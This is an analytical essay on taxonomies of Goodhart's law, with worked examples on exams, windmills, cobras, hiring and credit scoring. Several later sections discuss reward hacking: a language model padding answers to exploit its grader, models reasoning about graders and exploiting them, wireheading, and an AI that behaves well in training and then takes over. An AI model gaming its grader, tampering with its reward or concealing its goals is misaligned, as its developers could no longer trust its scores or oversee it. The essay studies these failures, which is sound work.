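*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* called causal effects a generalization of regressional ones, and we can test its example with the school's numbers. Let C be how informative an answer is, M its length and G its quality. In the model, selecting answers of length 4 gives an average quality of 2, compared with a starting average of 0, whereas Gao and colleagues expected selection on length to bring no gain in quality. Their claim is true of padding, which makes an answer longer without adding information.

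A more charitable reading is that the reward model already rewards informativeness and adds something for length. Beyond informativeness, selection then favors only the part of length that comes from wordiness, the term a. Wordiness is unrelated to quality, so it is noise in the ordinary regressional sense. This reading would also explain why Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to behave like regressional ones in their experiments. But it makes "causal" another word for the regressional category rather than a generalization of it.

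They add in a footnote that noise is a special case of their causal category, since it correlates with the sum of signal and noise but has no causal relation to the signal. But their description of causal effects starts from a feature that correlates with the gold score, whereas independent noise correlates only with the proxy. Both could belong to a broader category of anything that raises the proxy without raising the goal, but that category could also include gamed or extreme proxy values.

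The two effects can also occur together and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that half the answers of length 4 were naturally that long and the other half were average answers that someone padded. The natural ones have an average quality of 2 and the padded ones 0, so the group averages 1. Removing the padding raises the average among answers of length 4 back to 2, but the regressional gap between 2 and 4 remains.

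*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) widens the term "causal" in another direction. It studies an agent that changes its reports in response to how a principal scores them, and calls the change "a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart". Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as an adversarial effect because the agent makes the change, even though the principal's rule provokes it. They also call one subtype of adversarial effects causal.

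### Windmills and birds

Manheim and Garrabrant introduce the causal category with a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills. If he builds many in one area, they slow the wind and the model no longer holds. Manheim later wrote, in a discussion of control systems, that causal changes create regime changes. Since regime change is one of the two extremal subtypes, he seems to be admitting that the categories overlap.

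Some invented numbers make the resemblance closer. Suppose that each turbine takes 1 per cent off the site's original wind speed, and that a turbine's power is proportional to the cube of the speed. The output of n turbines, in units of one turbine in undisturbed wind, is

n × (1 − n/100)³

Ten turbines produce 7.3 units, 25 produce 10.5 and 50 produce only 6.25. A planner who trusts the old records expects 50 units from 50 turbines but gets less than ten would have produced. The old relation is nearly right for a single turbine, but its error grows as more are added. Total output rises and then falls, much as the goal curve did inside Garrabrant's circle.

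The sampling test has two possible results because what it calls a "world" could be either an empty site or a finished wind farm. If the planner samples empty sites with high recorded wind speeds, the records are accurate and the effect is gone, so it was causal. If he samples finished wind farms, those with 50 turbines also have slow wind, and the effect is still there.

A clause in the joint paper's summary definition excludes this case from the extremal category. It restricts extremal effects to those where selection for the metric moves the system into the new region, whereas the planner moved it there by building. The clause makes the categories exclusive, but only by stipulation, because the slower wind is a single mechanism that fits the rest of the extremal definition.

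It would be different if a second planner then chose a site from the old wind map. She has changed nothing, and her choice is bad because the first planner altered the conditions that the map describes. A new map would prevent her mistake but would not bring back the wind, so the two losses are separable, although one effect led to the other. Even her loss may not be extremal, because the comments on Garrabrant's post include the condition that optimization must itself have produced the mismatch, and hers did not.

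Manheim and Garrabrant also write that the windmill effect requires neither uncertainty nor incorrect understanding. Manheim's 2018 post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* states the opposite, that causal Goodhart is "always a mistake of understanding". The two claims seem to rely on different meanings of the law. A planner who knows the formula stops at 25 turbines, but this still invalidates the old records, so the relation can collapse without any mistake. Building 50 and losing output requires a mistake, or at least a lack of foresight.

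The post also proposes a cleaner division. If the regulator misunderstands the causal structure, the result may be regressional or extremal Goodhart, and the usual precautions against those effects still apply. It reserves causal Goodhart for cases where the regulator's action changes the causal structure. Manheim's example is a regulator who kills birds to protect crops and overlooks that the birds also eat other pests.

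The birds were eating pests all along, so killing them did not create that connection, and a better diagram of the farm would have included it from the start. The case therefore fits Manheim's description of a mistaken structure at least as well as his description of a changed one. It counts as causal because somebody acted on the mistake. Under the joint paper's rule, the same error gives a causal effect under intervention and some other effect under selection.

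A commenter who was "still a little fuzzy" about the category asked whether it meant that an AI's causal model moves outside the domain where it is valid as the AI changes the world. Described that way, the category is hard to distinguish from extremal effects. Manheim agreed only in part, and gave the example of someone asking an AI for a cup of H₂O. The AI knows that water has an ordinary and a heavy form, so it supplies equal amounts of each. The person didn't know that the request needed to rule this out, and the harm takes months to appear. This example could easily be extremal too, since "H₂O" is a good description of drinking water in all ordinary cases.

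### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and go on to the next, and only its final output matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes one path. It can't go back, and each decision affects what it can do next. This distinction is not quite the same as the one between selecting and intervening. The dog that waits for a high reading is a controller, because each period it waits uses up part of its life, but it isn't intervening, because waiting doesn't change the link between the barometer and the weather.

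Manheim used the distinction between selection and control to ask where each Goodhart effect matters. A pure controller can sample a state only by entering it, so it can't use Garrabrant's remedy of sampling worlds instead of producing them. Manheim concluded that regressional and extremal effects are the main danger for selection, and causal effects for control. In his running example, engineers select a rocket design by comparing candidates on a computer, and the guidance system then controls the finished rocket in flight. Test flights fall between the two. Engineers launch them only to sample, but enough launches leave debris in space that makes later tests more likely to end in a collision. Garrabrant's test assumes that sampling doesn't change what engineers sample from.

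In reply, Demski tentatively suggested applying the categories only to selection, with a possible exception for causal effects. A selection process scores its options by an explicit proxy, which an observer can compare with the goal. Many controllers contain no such score. For example, people infer a thermostat's goal from watching it keep a room at 20 degrees, and it isn't clear what the separate proxy would be. He thought causal effects arise in selection only when a controller uses selection to decide what to do. For example, a planner searches for the best plan according to its model of the world and then carries it out, and the causal effect is an error in the model.

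This account brings the causal category very close to model insufficiency, the extremal subtype in which selection exploits a simplified model. The two are the same while the planner is still searching. The regulator's intervention makes the effect causal under the joint paper's definition only when the planner acts. Demski soon withdrew the suggestion that the categories shouldn't apply to controllers and said instead that they apply in a more complicated way. *Selection vs Control* ends with a similar doubt, suggesting that its distinction may separate kinds of analysis better than kinds of object. For example, a chess program is a controller when it plays a game against a person and a selection process when it searches through possible moves.

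### What reinforcement learning does

Reinforcement learning appears to involve both selecting and intervening. The system acts on its surroundings during training, and the algorithm makes rewarded actions more frequent. Demski observes that researchers first conceived of reinforcement learning as a way for a system to do well while it learns, but now often use it to produce a finished system, in which case only the result matters, as with selection.

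Ashton tested whether this kind of learning can distinguish a genuine high reading from one that the dog has produced. The dog gains 8 points for a walk in the sun without a coat, loses 8 for one in the rain, and loses 1 for each period it spends waiting or pressing the button. Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. DQN learns from stored experience, whichever strategy produced it, while A2C learns only from experience produced by its current strategy.

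When the dogs couldn't observe the air pressure, all ten A2C dogs learned to wait for a high reading and scored 4.15 on average. All ten DQN dogs pressed the button whenever the reading was low, and averaged 2.05. When Ashton let them see the pressure, none of them pressed the button. In a second experiment, where pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, A2C again found the best strategy every time and scored 3.58 without seeing the pressure, compared with 0.87 for DQN.

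Ashton hypothesizes that DQN fails because its stored experiences don't include the dog's previous action. Genuine high readings therefore look the same as manufactured ones, and the good walks that follow genuine readings make manufacturing them look worthwhile. On this account, the algorithm pooled data from selection with data from intervention. *Goodhart Taxonomy* could not come up with a good AI example of a causal effect and expected AI systems to avoid such errors easily. DQN's failure is evidence against that expectation, although the problem is tiny, Ashton used default settings, and A2C had no trouble with it.

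In this experiment the reward was the dog's true goal, and the dog used the barometer only as a proxy. Suppose instead that a developer wants the dog to walk in the sun but rewards it for leaving the house while the barometer reads high. Waiting and pressing both earn the reward on every walk, but pressing gets the dog out sooner, after half a period on average instead of a whole one. If the score falls with each period that passes, a developer who picks the strategy with the higher score will choose pressing. Half the dog's walks will then follow a press instead of a genuine high reading, and it will have sun on 66 per cent of its walks instead of 82.

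The developer has only selected between two strategies that were available anyway, while the dog has intervened. Sampling strategies with high scores causes the loss, which sampling days with high readings would remove. Whether training selects or intervenes therefore depends on whether we consider the developer or the dog, and neither performs both operations on the same thing.

For language models there is a special case in which reinforcement learning amounts to pure selection. Suppose the training maximizes the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible result gives each answer x the probability

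p*(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M(x)/λ)

where p(x) is its probability under the original model. Two answers with the same score keep the same odds relative to each other, so the goal curve for any given question stays exactly where it was. The training has made high-scoring answers more common without changing what a high score indicates. Padding would show up as a change in that curve.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no penalty. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which does preserve the goal curve for each question. The two methods produced fairly similar plots of gold score against proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. The early gap would be expected if reinforcement learning were changing answers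 in ways that raised only the proxy, but the later peak suggests the opposite. Even two methods of pure selection can give different averages if one spreads its proxy scores more widely, so the comparison doesn't show how much intervention occurred.

### Wireheading

Demski told Manheim that he had never been comfortable putting wireheading into any of the four categories, and wondered whether he had been applying the distinction between selection and control without noticing. In ordinary selection, the system has access to the proxy but not to the true value. He thought wireheading makes sense only where the system has partial access to the true value and cuts the connection. While people control the reward button, a press gives the system some information about whether they approve. Once the system controls the button, a press no longer gives it that information, just as the barometer no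 longer indicates the weather after the dog has pressed it.

*Embedded Agency* had described wireheading both as a cluster of extreme outliers and as a broken causal link. Each description fits one part of the developer's problem with the dog. Developers who search possible behaviours for the highest reward will find a few that tamper with the button, and they see these as outliers found by selection. The system that tampers with the button is intervening on its own reward, which breaks the causal link.

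Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions don't allow the effect to be both extremal and causal at once, because a causal effect has to come from the regulator's own act. If the developers are the regulator, the effect isn't causal for them, because the system did the tampering. If the system is the regulator, the effect can be causal, but only if the system's goal was the behaviour people wanted. If its goal was to have the button pressed, it has achieved that goal and nothing has failed from its standpoint. Naming the regulator therefore removes the apparent overlap.

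It does not settle which category applies to the developers, because another party with its own goal may have done the tampering. grue_slinky suggests defining wireheading as an adversarial effect in which an agent has so much influence over the reports that deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. grue_slinky compares this with executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, who inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on reported earnings, and asks whether the two belong "in the same bucket". The executives certainly had goals of their own. It is less clear whether a system that has simply learned which actions bring reward has one. If it doesn't, only the outliers remain to be explained for the developers, and those are an extremal effect.

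## Whether gaming by an agent is a kind of extremal effect

The executives at Fannie Mae had their own goals, but their behaviour can also be described without reference to goals, as choosing the actions that most increased their bonuses. A wide search for such actions tends to find ones that were rare before the bonuses existed, such as inflating an earnings statement. Reported earnings had tracked real earnings under ordinary actions, but they stop doing so under the rare ones. On this argument, gaming is an extremal effect in which the search covers an agent's possible actions instead of the regulator's options. The extremal category would then include the adversarial one.

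*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the argument some support. Garrabrant writes that adversarial effects may take advantage of extremal ones, because an adversary can manipulate a few cases with extreme proxy values more easily than all cases. But an adversary need not always exploit extreme cases.

### Agents who stop at the mark

The argument's first step assumes that agents push their reward as high as possible, which they have no reason to do if effort has a cost and a modest result is enough. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a decision-maker who publishes a rule for accepting people, who can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to a person and rejection −1. People whom the rule already accepts do nothing, while those it rejects make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, but only if that cost is less than 2.

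Suppose that honest exam marks measure knowledge exactly and are normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. The pass mark is 60. Pupils can also gain marks without learning anything, for instance by pestering the examiner, but each extra mark takes effort, and passing is worth the effort of gaining at most 4. Everyone with an honest mark between 56 and 60 therefore raises it to exactly 60 this way. These pupils make up 15.5 per cent of all pupils and nearly a quarter of those who pass. The average knowledge of those who pass drops from 68.0 to 65.6.

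Every false mark is a 60, which is an ordinary score. Marks above 60 are still exact, so a university that admits only the highest scorers avoids the false ones. A basketball team that recruits only the tallest men, by contrast, would select Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.

The remedies differ too. For extremal effects, Garrabrant recommends settling for less than the highest proxy value, but this school should raise its pass mark. If the mark is 64, pupils with honest marks between 60 and 64 will pester the examiner until they reach it, while those below 60 will not find it worth the effort. The right pupils then pass, although 15.5 per cent of the year have to pester the examiner for a pass they deserve.

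Real records contain similar clusters. The economics research website VoxEU reported that more than 10 per cent of patients at major English emergency departments left in the ten minutes before their stay reached a four-hour target. Some may have got their treatment sooner, so the cluster alone doesn't prove gaming. Gaming is less doubtful in New York's high school exit exams, where Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimate that teachers inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the cutoffs.

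### Ordinary marks and unusual actions

A defender of the argument can reply that the action is unusual even if the resulting mark isn't, since few pupils pestered examiners before the pass mark existed. Hardt and colleagues' own example works the same way. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so a school might use the number of books to decide whom to admit, and parents might respond by filling an attic with unread ones. Many households own 500 books, but very few buy 400 of them in the month before applications close.

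Whether an unusual action is enough to make a case extremal depends on which of Manheim and Garrabrant's two wordings defines the category. In one place, they describe it as covering worlds where "the proxy takes an extreme value", which excludes both the exam and the books. In their summary, they instead describe selection that pushes the system into a region where old relationships no longer hold. That could cover both cases if a region can be a set of unusual actions.

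But the second wording is then too broad, because it covers nearly every Goodhart effect and not just gaming. The planner who built 50 windmills also did something unusual, and the pattern in the old wind records no longer held as a result, so causal effects would count as extremal too. Since Manheim and Garrabrant define every Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relation between proxy and goal, "extremal" would mean little more than "not regressional".

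Some gaming doesn't require an unusual action. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions loan applicants who hold several credit cards to look more creditworthy. Suppose that 30 per cent of a bank's applicants have always held two cards and that 90 per cent of these repay their loans, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The bank starts lending only to people with two cards, and half of the others open a second one. The share of two-card applicants who repay falls from 90 to 74 per cent. Opening a second card was already common before the bank's decision, but now different people do it, to qualify for a loan.

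### What secrecy removes

Hiding the measure tests whether gaming is distinct from extremal effects without relying on a definition of "unusual". If pupils don't know that a mark of 60 matters, a pupil who would honestly score 57 still scores 57, and the average knowledge of those who pass returns to 68.0. If a team hides that it recruits by height, Wadlow still needs leg braces. Garrabrant's circle doesn't change either, because nothing in it responds to the regulator. Secrecy therefore removes the gaming but not these extremal effects, as expected if the mechanisms are distinct.

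Secrecy works less well as practical advice. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", since a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. Ghalme and colleagues cite a German project that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit scores of the agency SCHUFA. They also show that a rule people can partly guess may do worse than a published one. For a rule already adjusted to allow for gaming, they define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it.

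The school can suffer this loss too. Suppose it sets the pass mark at 64 to allow for gaming but keeps the number secret, and the pupils guess 63. Those with honest marks between 60 and 63 pester their way up to 63 and fail. Those between 63 and 64 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail as well. Fewer than 4 per cent of honest marks lie between the guess and the real pass mark, but 15.5 per cent of the year fail because of the wrong guess, all of whom would have passed if the school had published the number. People who game a rule cluster at its threshold, so a small error affects many of them at once. The loss can also be negative, because a wrong guess sometimes corrects the decision-maker's own mistakes by chance.

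When used to tell the two effects apart, the test depends only on what would happen if nobody responded, so leaks don't matter. But a failure that the test identifies as gaming can also be extremal. Suppose that a team pays its scouts for each inch of a recruit's height, and they search the world and bring back Wadlow. If the scouts hadn't known how the team would calculate their pay, they would have looked for somebody who could play. Secrecy would have prevented this failure, which makes it gaming. It is also extremal, even on the stricter wording, because the recruit's extreme height causes it. The two categories overlap here because a single mechanism satisfies both definitions, although the exam example shows that neither the pass mark nor gaming in general requires an extreme value.

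### An agent that selects first

The pupils change their own scores, but an agent can also game a measure by choosing which cases reach the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant model this under the name of Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Their model has a proxy and a goal for each party, with R for the regulator and A for the agent:

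M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

Suppose a hospital chooses suppliers by a score, M_R, that combines their quality, G_R, with the polish of their presentations, X. Polish is unrelated to quality. An adviser who cares only about his commission, G_A, draws up the shortlist. He knows how the hospital will score suppliers, so he shortlists those for which commission multiplied by polish is high.

That product is high when commission and polish are both well above average, but also when both are well below it. The shortlist as a whole therefore pays no more commission than any other. But on this shortlist, the polished suppliers are the ones that pay high commissions. The hospital picks suppliers with high scores, who tend to be polished, so it tends to choose the ones that pay the adviser well.

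If quality, commission and polish are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, the averages are as follows.

| The adviser's shortlist | Commission across the shortlist | Quality at a score of 2 | Commission at a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every supplier | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The half with M_A above 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| The tenth with M_A above 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

This works even if the hospital selects weakly. If it rejects only the lower-scoring half of the second shortlist, the average commission rises from 0 to 0.4. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic", since the metric is no use to the agent until the regulator selects. The metric is useless before selection only if polish averages 0, a condition the joint paper leaves out. If average polish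 is positive, a high M_A goes with a high commission even before the hospital selects.

The second shortlist doesn't lower the quality the hospital gets, so the hospital is worse off only if the commission comes out of its own budget. The third halves the quality it gets at a score of 2. The adviser keeps only suppliers whose polish is far above or far below average, so polish accounts for more of any high score. This makes the proxy noisier and the regressional effect worse.

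This does not seem extremal. Without the adviser, about one supplier in 13 would score above 2, and the equation for the hospital's score is the same for every supplier. Although a defender of the reduction could point out that the third shortlist contains only extreme values of the adviser's own metric, the second contains half of all suppliers and already diverts the hospital's selection towards his commission.

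### Who causes the failure, and how

If the adversarial category only describes who causes a failure, gaming need not involve extremal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial effects by whether the regulator has offered the agent an incentive, and each kind can cause failure in more than one way.

In **adversarial misalignment**, the agent has its own goal and acts before the regulator selects by M, knowing that the regulator will do so. The adviser is one example. Manheim gives another from electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization method, where a power plant's owner can schedule maintenance to move the price in the owner's favour. He says that the energy company Enron did this legally. According to the joint paper, the resulting failure may be extremal, regressional or causal.

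In a **cobra effect**, the regulator rewards the agent for raising M, so the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus M. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The authorities had assumed that dead cobras came from the wild, but breeding, which had previously supplied none, became a second source. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect. They class the breeders' action as metric manipulation, one of their causal subtypes, with the agent doing the manipulating. The count doesn't have to be extreme, since a town could replace all its hunters with breeders and still hand in no more snakes than before.

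In a **non-causal cobra effect**, the agent responds to the reward by selecting cases, which produces an extremal effect or a worse regressional one. The scouts who brought back Wadlow are an example.

The basketball team can therefore suffer each kind of failure at its own hands or at someone else's.

| How the proxy fails | The team causes it | Somebody else causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection picks up error | The team recruits by height and gets men who play less well than their height suggests | Scouts on pay by the inch pass over good players for slightly taller ones |
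| Selection reaches an unfamiliar region | The team looks for the tallest man alive and finds Wadlow | The scouts find Wadlow |
| An intervention changes the measurement | A coach measures his players in thick-soled shoes | A player grows his hair up |

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) lists mechanisms, including a regressional and an extremal one, and separately classifies failures by whether they came from an honest attempt to optimize the proxy or from deliberate exploitation.

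Manheim's later paper drops the adversarial category from its list of basic failures. The list, which Manheim describes as complete, contains the regressional effect, the two extremal subtypes and the causal effect. He wrote in a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* that all multi-agent failures are "actually single agent failure modes" that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination. He therefore agrees that gaming isn't a new mechanism, but he allows it to work through any of the four on his list, only two of which are extremal.

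A second party can cause a failure without gaming anything. In one of Manheim's models of coordination, several agents share a goal that improves with their combined activity up to a threshold and collapses beyond it, but each agent sees only its own part. Suppose that ten fishing fleets work waters that can sustain a total catch of 100 tonnes a week. If every fleet raises its weekly catch from 9 tonnes to 11, the stock collapses, although no fleet has landed an unusual amount. In a real case that Manheim cites, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Both failures are extremal because the agents pushed a system far outside its normal range, but nobody tried to exploit a measure in either case. The adversarial category therefore requires another party with a different goal, whereas the fleets in this model share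 the same one.

### Gaming as an intervention

If gaming belonged to only one of the other categories, the causal category would be a stronger candidate than the extremal one. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats a person's response to a decision rule as an intervention. The response is improvement if it changes both the prediction and the quality the rule is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction.

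In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more will improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but will only look better if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. The direction of causation determines which happens, whether an applicant contributes one more line of code or a hundred thousand.

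The secrecy test detects whether people respond to a measure, but it doesn't distinguish real improvement from gaming. A company that hides its interest in open-source work stops applicants from responding to that interest, so it loses any real improvement along with the gaming.

A rule that rewards a mere symptom of quality might seem bound to encourage gaming, but Miller and colleagues construct a counterexample. Let X be how much an applicant has practised, Y the applicant's skill and Z the work that the company can see:

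Y = X + noise

Z = Y + noise

The company rewards only visible work (Z), which has no effect on skill. Applicants can change both practice (X) and visible work, and in some cases raising both takes less effort than raising visible work alone. Suppose the effort of adding a units of practice and b units of visible work is ½(1.25a² − ab + b²), and each unit of visible work earns a reward of 1. An applicant then does best by raising practice by 0.5 units and visible work by 1.25 units.

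Skill rises by 0.5, so Miller and colleagues' definition counts this as improvement. But visible work has risen two and a half times as much as skill, so the company's engineers are better, but the proxy now overstates their skill. The old relation between proxy and goal has failed, much as the mock exam lost its value when the school trained its pupils. The definition depends only on whether average skill has risen, so it doesn't capture this inflation of the proxy.

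Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concludes from this that handling such responses requires some assumptions about the causal structure.

Their framework describes the pestering pupils and the cobra breeders well, but it doesn't fit every kind of gaming. The adviser and the scouts don't intervene on anything they measure. They choose among suppliers and players who would have been the same without them. Gaming can therefore work through either selection or intervention, which is why it can't all be placed in the causal category or all in the extremal one.

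### A trained model and its grader

With pupils and scouts, the agent and the regulator are clearly different people. An AI model that exploits its grader is harder to classify, because the developers' own optimization produced it. Suppose that a reward model overrates long answers and that training produces a language model that pads its answers. One description is that the developers searched through possible models by score and found one that scored higher than its quality warranted. The failure is then regressional or extremal, and the developers are the only party involved. Another description is that the language model has learned what the grader rewards and supplies it. In that case the model is an agent and the failure is adversarial.

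*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the adversarial category for a model that "actively manipulates the proxy". The 2022 paper considers its own models not powerful enough to do this and warns that its formulas might break down for models that are. Since then, AI developers and outside evaluators have reported models that discuss in their written reasoning how a test or grader works and then exploit it. Such reasoning can misrepresent what drives a model's choices, so it doesn't prove intent. Still, these cases are much closer than the padding example to an agent that knows the rule.

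Both descriptions can also be true at once. *Embedded Agency* warns that searching a space rich enough to contain agents risks "the space itself doing optimization". The developers search among models and may find one that itself searches among actions. If training has given that model a goal that includes the score, Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for the cobra effect applies to it, with the reward as the incentive.

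An adapted secrecy test can help separate the cases. Hiding the grader during training proves little, because every reward reveals something about it, just as a bank's decisions reveal its rule. After training, though, developers can vary what they tell the model about the grading. If the model pads its answers even when told that long answers will lose marks, padding is a habit that the developers' own search selected. If it pads only when it expects a grader that likes long answers, it is responding to the measure, as the pupils responded to the pass mark. A model that has learned a separate habit for each kind of instruction would also pass as an agent, so the test can show that a model responds to the measure but not why.

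In Garrabrant's original AI example of an adversarial effect, an AI behaves exactly as people want in training, where it lacks the power to take over, and pursues its own goal once it has that power. The developers' proxy is good behaviour in training. The AI is far from an outlier on this proxy, because in training it looks the same as an AI that would go on behaving well. Looking only at moderate scores would not help the developers tell the two apart.

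*Goodhart Taxonomy* tentatively suggests a remedy for adversaries inside a search, though Garrabrant stresses that it is not a good plan. The regulator picks a very simple proxy and optimizes it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. His example is a search for a plan to reach Mars. A complicated search might return a plan to build a superintelligent AI that gets people there and also kills them. If the search rewards only the earliest arrival, a plan that builds a rocket directly may win, because building the AI would take longer. But the winning plan would probably also involve an acceleration that no passenger could survive, so harder optimization might defeat the adversary while making the extremal effect fatal.

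## How the analyst's model of proxy and goal decides the category

A language model that pads its answers can count as an option that the developers' search picked out, or as an agent that exploits their grader. Cases like this suggest an argument against the whole taxonomy:

1. Each category refers to a relation between proxy and goal in some model of the situation.
2. Several models can fit the same observations.
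3. The observations therefore don't determine the category.

If this is right, two analysts could agree on all the observations and still classify the same failure differently, without either being wrong. The categories might be mutually exclusive within each analyst's model, but that would be little help to someone choosing a remedy.

### Three explanations of one correlation

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of people who care about health but measure steps. Suppose an employer does this, and that steps (M) and health (G) both have a normal distribution across its staff, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. At least three causal models produce these figures:

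- Walking improves health: G = 0.5M + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.75.
- Healthy people walk more: M = 0.5G + noise, with the same variance.
- Free time (C) increases both: M = 0.71C + noise and G = 0.71C + noise, where C has a variance of 1 and each noise term has a variance of 0.5.

The means, variances and correlation determine a joint normal distribution, so the three models make the same predictions about how healthy people are at each number of steps, and data on a million more employees wouldn't help the employer choose between them.

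Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* builds on an earlier scheme that sorts proxies by their position in a causal diagram. For example, money is a cause of happiness, and a test for common contaminants reflects an effect of water quality. A job test shares a cause with good work, since both depend on skill. The scheme also includes proxies with no real connection to the goal, such as the number of pirates as a proxy for global temperature, because pirate numbers fell over the same two centuries in which the world warmed.

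The employer's three models differ in what they predict once somebody acts:

| Model | Average health of staff selected for M = 2 | Average health if the employer sets M to 2 | Average steps if the employer sets G to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking improves health | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Healthy people walk more | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Free time increases both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An employer who only hires people by their step counts doesn't need to know which model is true. Under every model, the new staff have an average health of 1, and the shortfall from 2 is regressional. The category depends on the model only if the employer makes people walk, which produces a causal effect under the second and third models but not the first. But making people walk also produces the missing evidence about which model is true.

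### What a trial can decide

The employer could have a random half of the staff walk more for a few months, then compare their health with the other half's. If health rises by half a unit for each unit of steps, the first model is right. If it doesn't rise, the employer could run a second trial, improving some people's health by other means to see whether they then walk more. The second scan of the scholarship fund's scripts was the same kind of test.

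The 2026 talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* supports this reply. It argues that a correlation between a surrogate (another word for a proxy) and its target leaves open whether improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimization gets stronger. The talk compares optimization to the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Optimizing a surrogate is similarly useful only while each improvement in it matches an improvement in the target.

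The match between proxy and goal can fail at some later point, so one successful trial isn't enough to show that it will hold. An extra half-hour of walking may improve health, while an extra four hours damages people's knees. Even a proxy that causes the goal can fail in this way. In the scheme that Mateusz builds on, money makes people happier, but someone who keeps pursuing it eventually gives up the free time and friendships that also made them happy.

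A trial also needs a record of what the experimenter did, and the lack of one is probably what misled Ashton's DQN dogs.

If suitable trials can be run, the third step of the argument holds only for the observations collected so far. The analyst just lacks evidence, like a doctor who sees a rash that two diseases can cause. To show that the categories are arbitrary, the argument must identify choices that no further evidence could settle. Four choices might qualify: which variables the model includes, which measure counts as the proxy, which cases count as ordinary, and which party counts as the regulator.

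### Which variables to include

*Constructing Goodhart* uses an old story in which Soviet authorities judged nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In the post's simplified diagram, the number, size and strength of the nails together determine their economic value.

Suppose every nail used to weigh 10 grams, and factories differed only in how much steel they received. The number of nails and their total value then rose together. Once the number of nails becomes the target, a factory that used to make 100,000 good nails from a tonne of steel makes 2 million half-gram nails that nobody can use.

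An analyst whose diagram contains only the number of nails and their value will find that the relation between them held up to 100,000 nails and broke somewhere before 2 million. This looks like a change in regime, so the analyst would classify the case as extremal. If the diagram also includes size, the analyst will find that no relation broke, because value always depended on both number and size, and the factory increased the number by reducing the size. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the cobra effect in this second way, as an agent changing a cause that was "unobserved or constant" in the structure the regulator had considered.

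Mateusz argues more generally that setting the values of a causal diagram's variables cannot, strictly speaking, change the diagram. It may appear to when the strength of an arrow depends on a variable the diagram leaves out, as the strength of the arrow from number to value depends on size.

A complete diagram removes the regulator's mistake, but not necessarily the causal category. A teacher with a complete diagram of the mock exam would have predicted that writing 4 on every paper would achieve nothing, but doing so would still have broken the relation between the marks and the real exam. A complete diagram therefore rules out causal effects only if, as *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* claims, they always involve a mistake.

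*A Model of Goodhart's Law* gives another example, in which the goal is to collect diamonds but rocks earn the same reward. The post classifies this as tampering, one of its causal mechanisms, because collecting rocks raises the reward without affecting the goal. If the diagram had no separate variable for rocks, the reward would equal the number of diamonds plus an error, and a developer who chose between robots by reward would appear to face a regressional effect.

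In both examples, the analysts can settle most of their disagreement by comparing predictions. The diagram that includes size predicts everything that the one without it does, and also what happens when a factory makes smaller nails. The diagram that includes rocks predicts what a robot will gain from a field with no diamonds. Evidence therefore favours the larger diagram whenever the extra variable can change. There may be no final diagram that includes everything, but an analyst who leaves out size can't reasonably claim that the break at high numbers is unexplained.

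When the regulator uses a system that learns from data, the analyst has no choice about some of these variables. Majka and colleagues distinguish three causal structures: ordinary confounding by a shared cause, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade adapted from earlier work. Each contains the goal, the proxy, and the covariates, which are the variables the system learns from, and some also contain hidden variables. Whether a variable is a covariate or hidden depends on what the system received, which anyone with access to the training data can check.

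### What counts as the proxy, and as the goal

A basketball player grows his hair so that scouts will measure him as taller. If the proxy is his true height, its relation to skill hasn't changed, and the scouts have misread it. If the proxy is his recorded height, the relation has changed, because the number has gone up and his skill hasn't. The same distinction applies to a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as an extremal effect, which it is if the proxy is the reading. If the proxy is the true wind speed, its relation to damage hasn't changed.

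The definitions describe the proxy as what the regulator acts on, which gives the analyst a rule for choosing it. A team that recruits from a list of recorded heights is acting on recorded heights, even if its coach says he is looking for tall players. The choice would be open only if nobody knew what the team had used, which its records could probably show.

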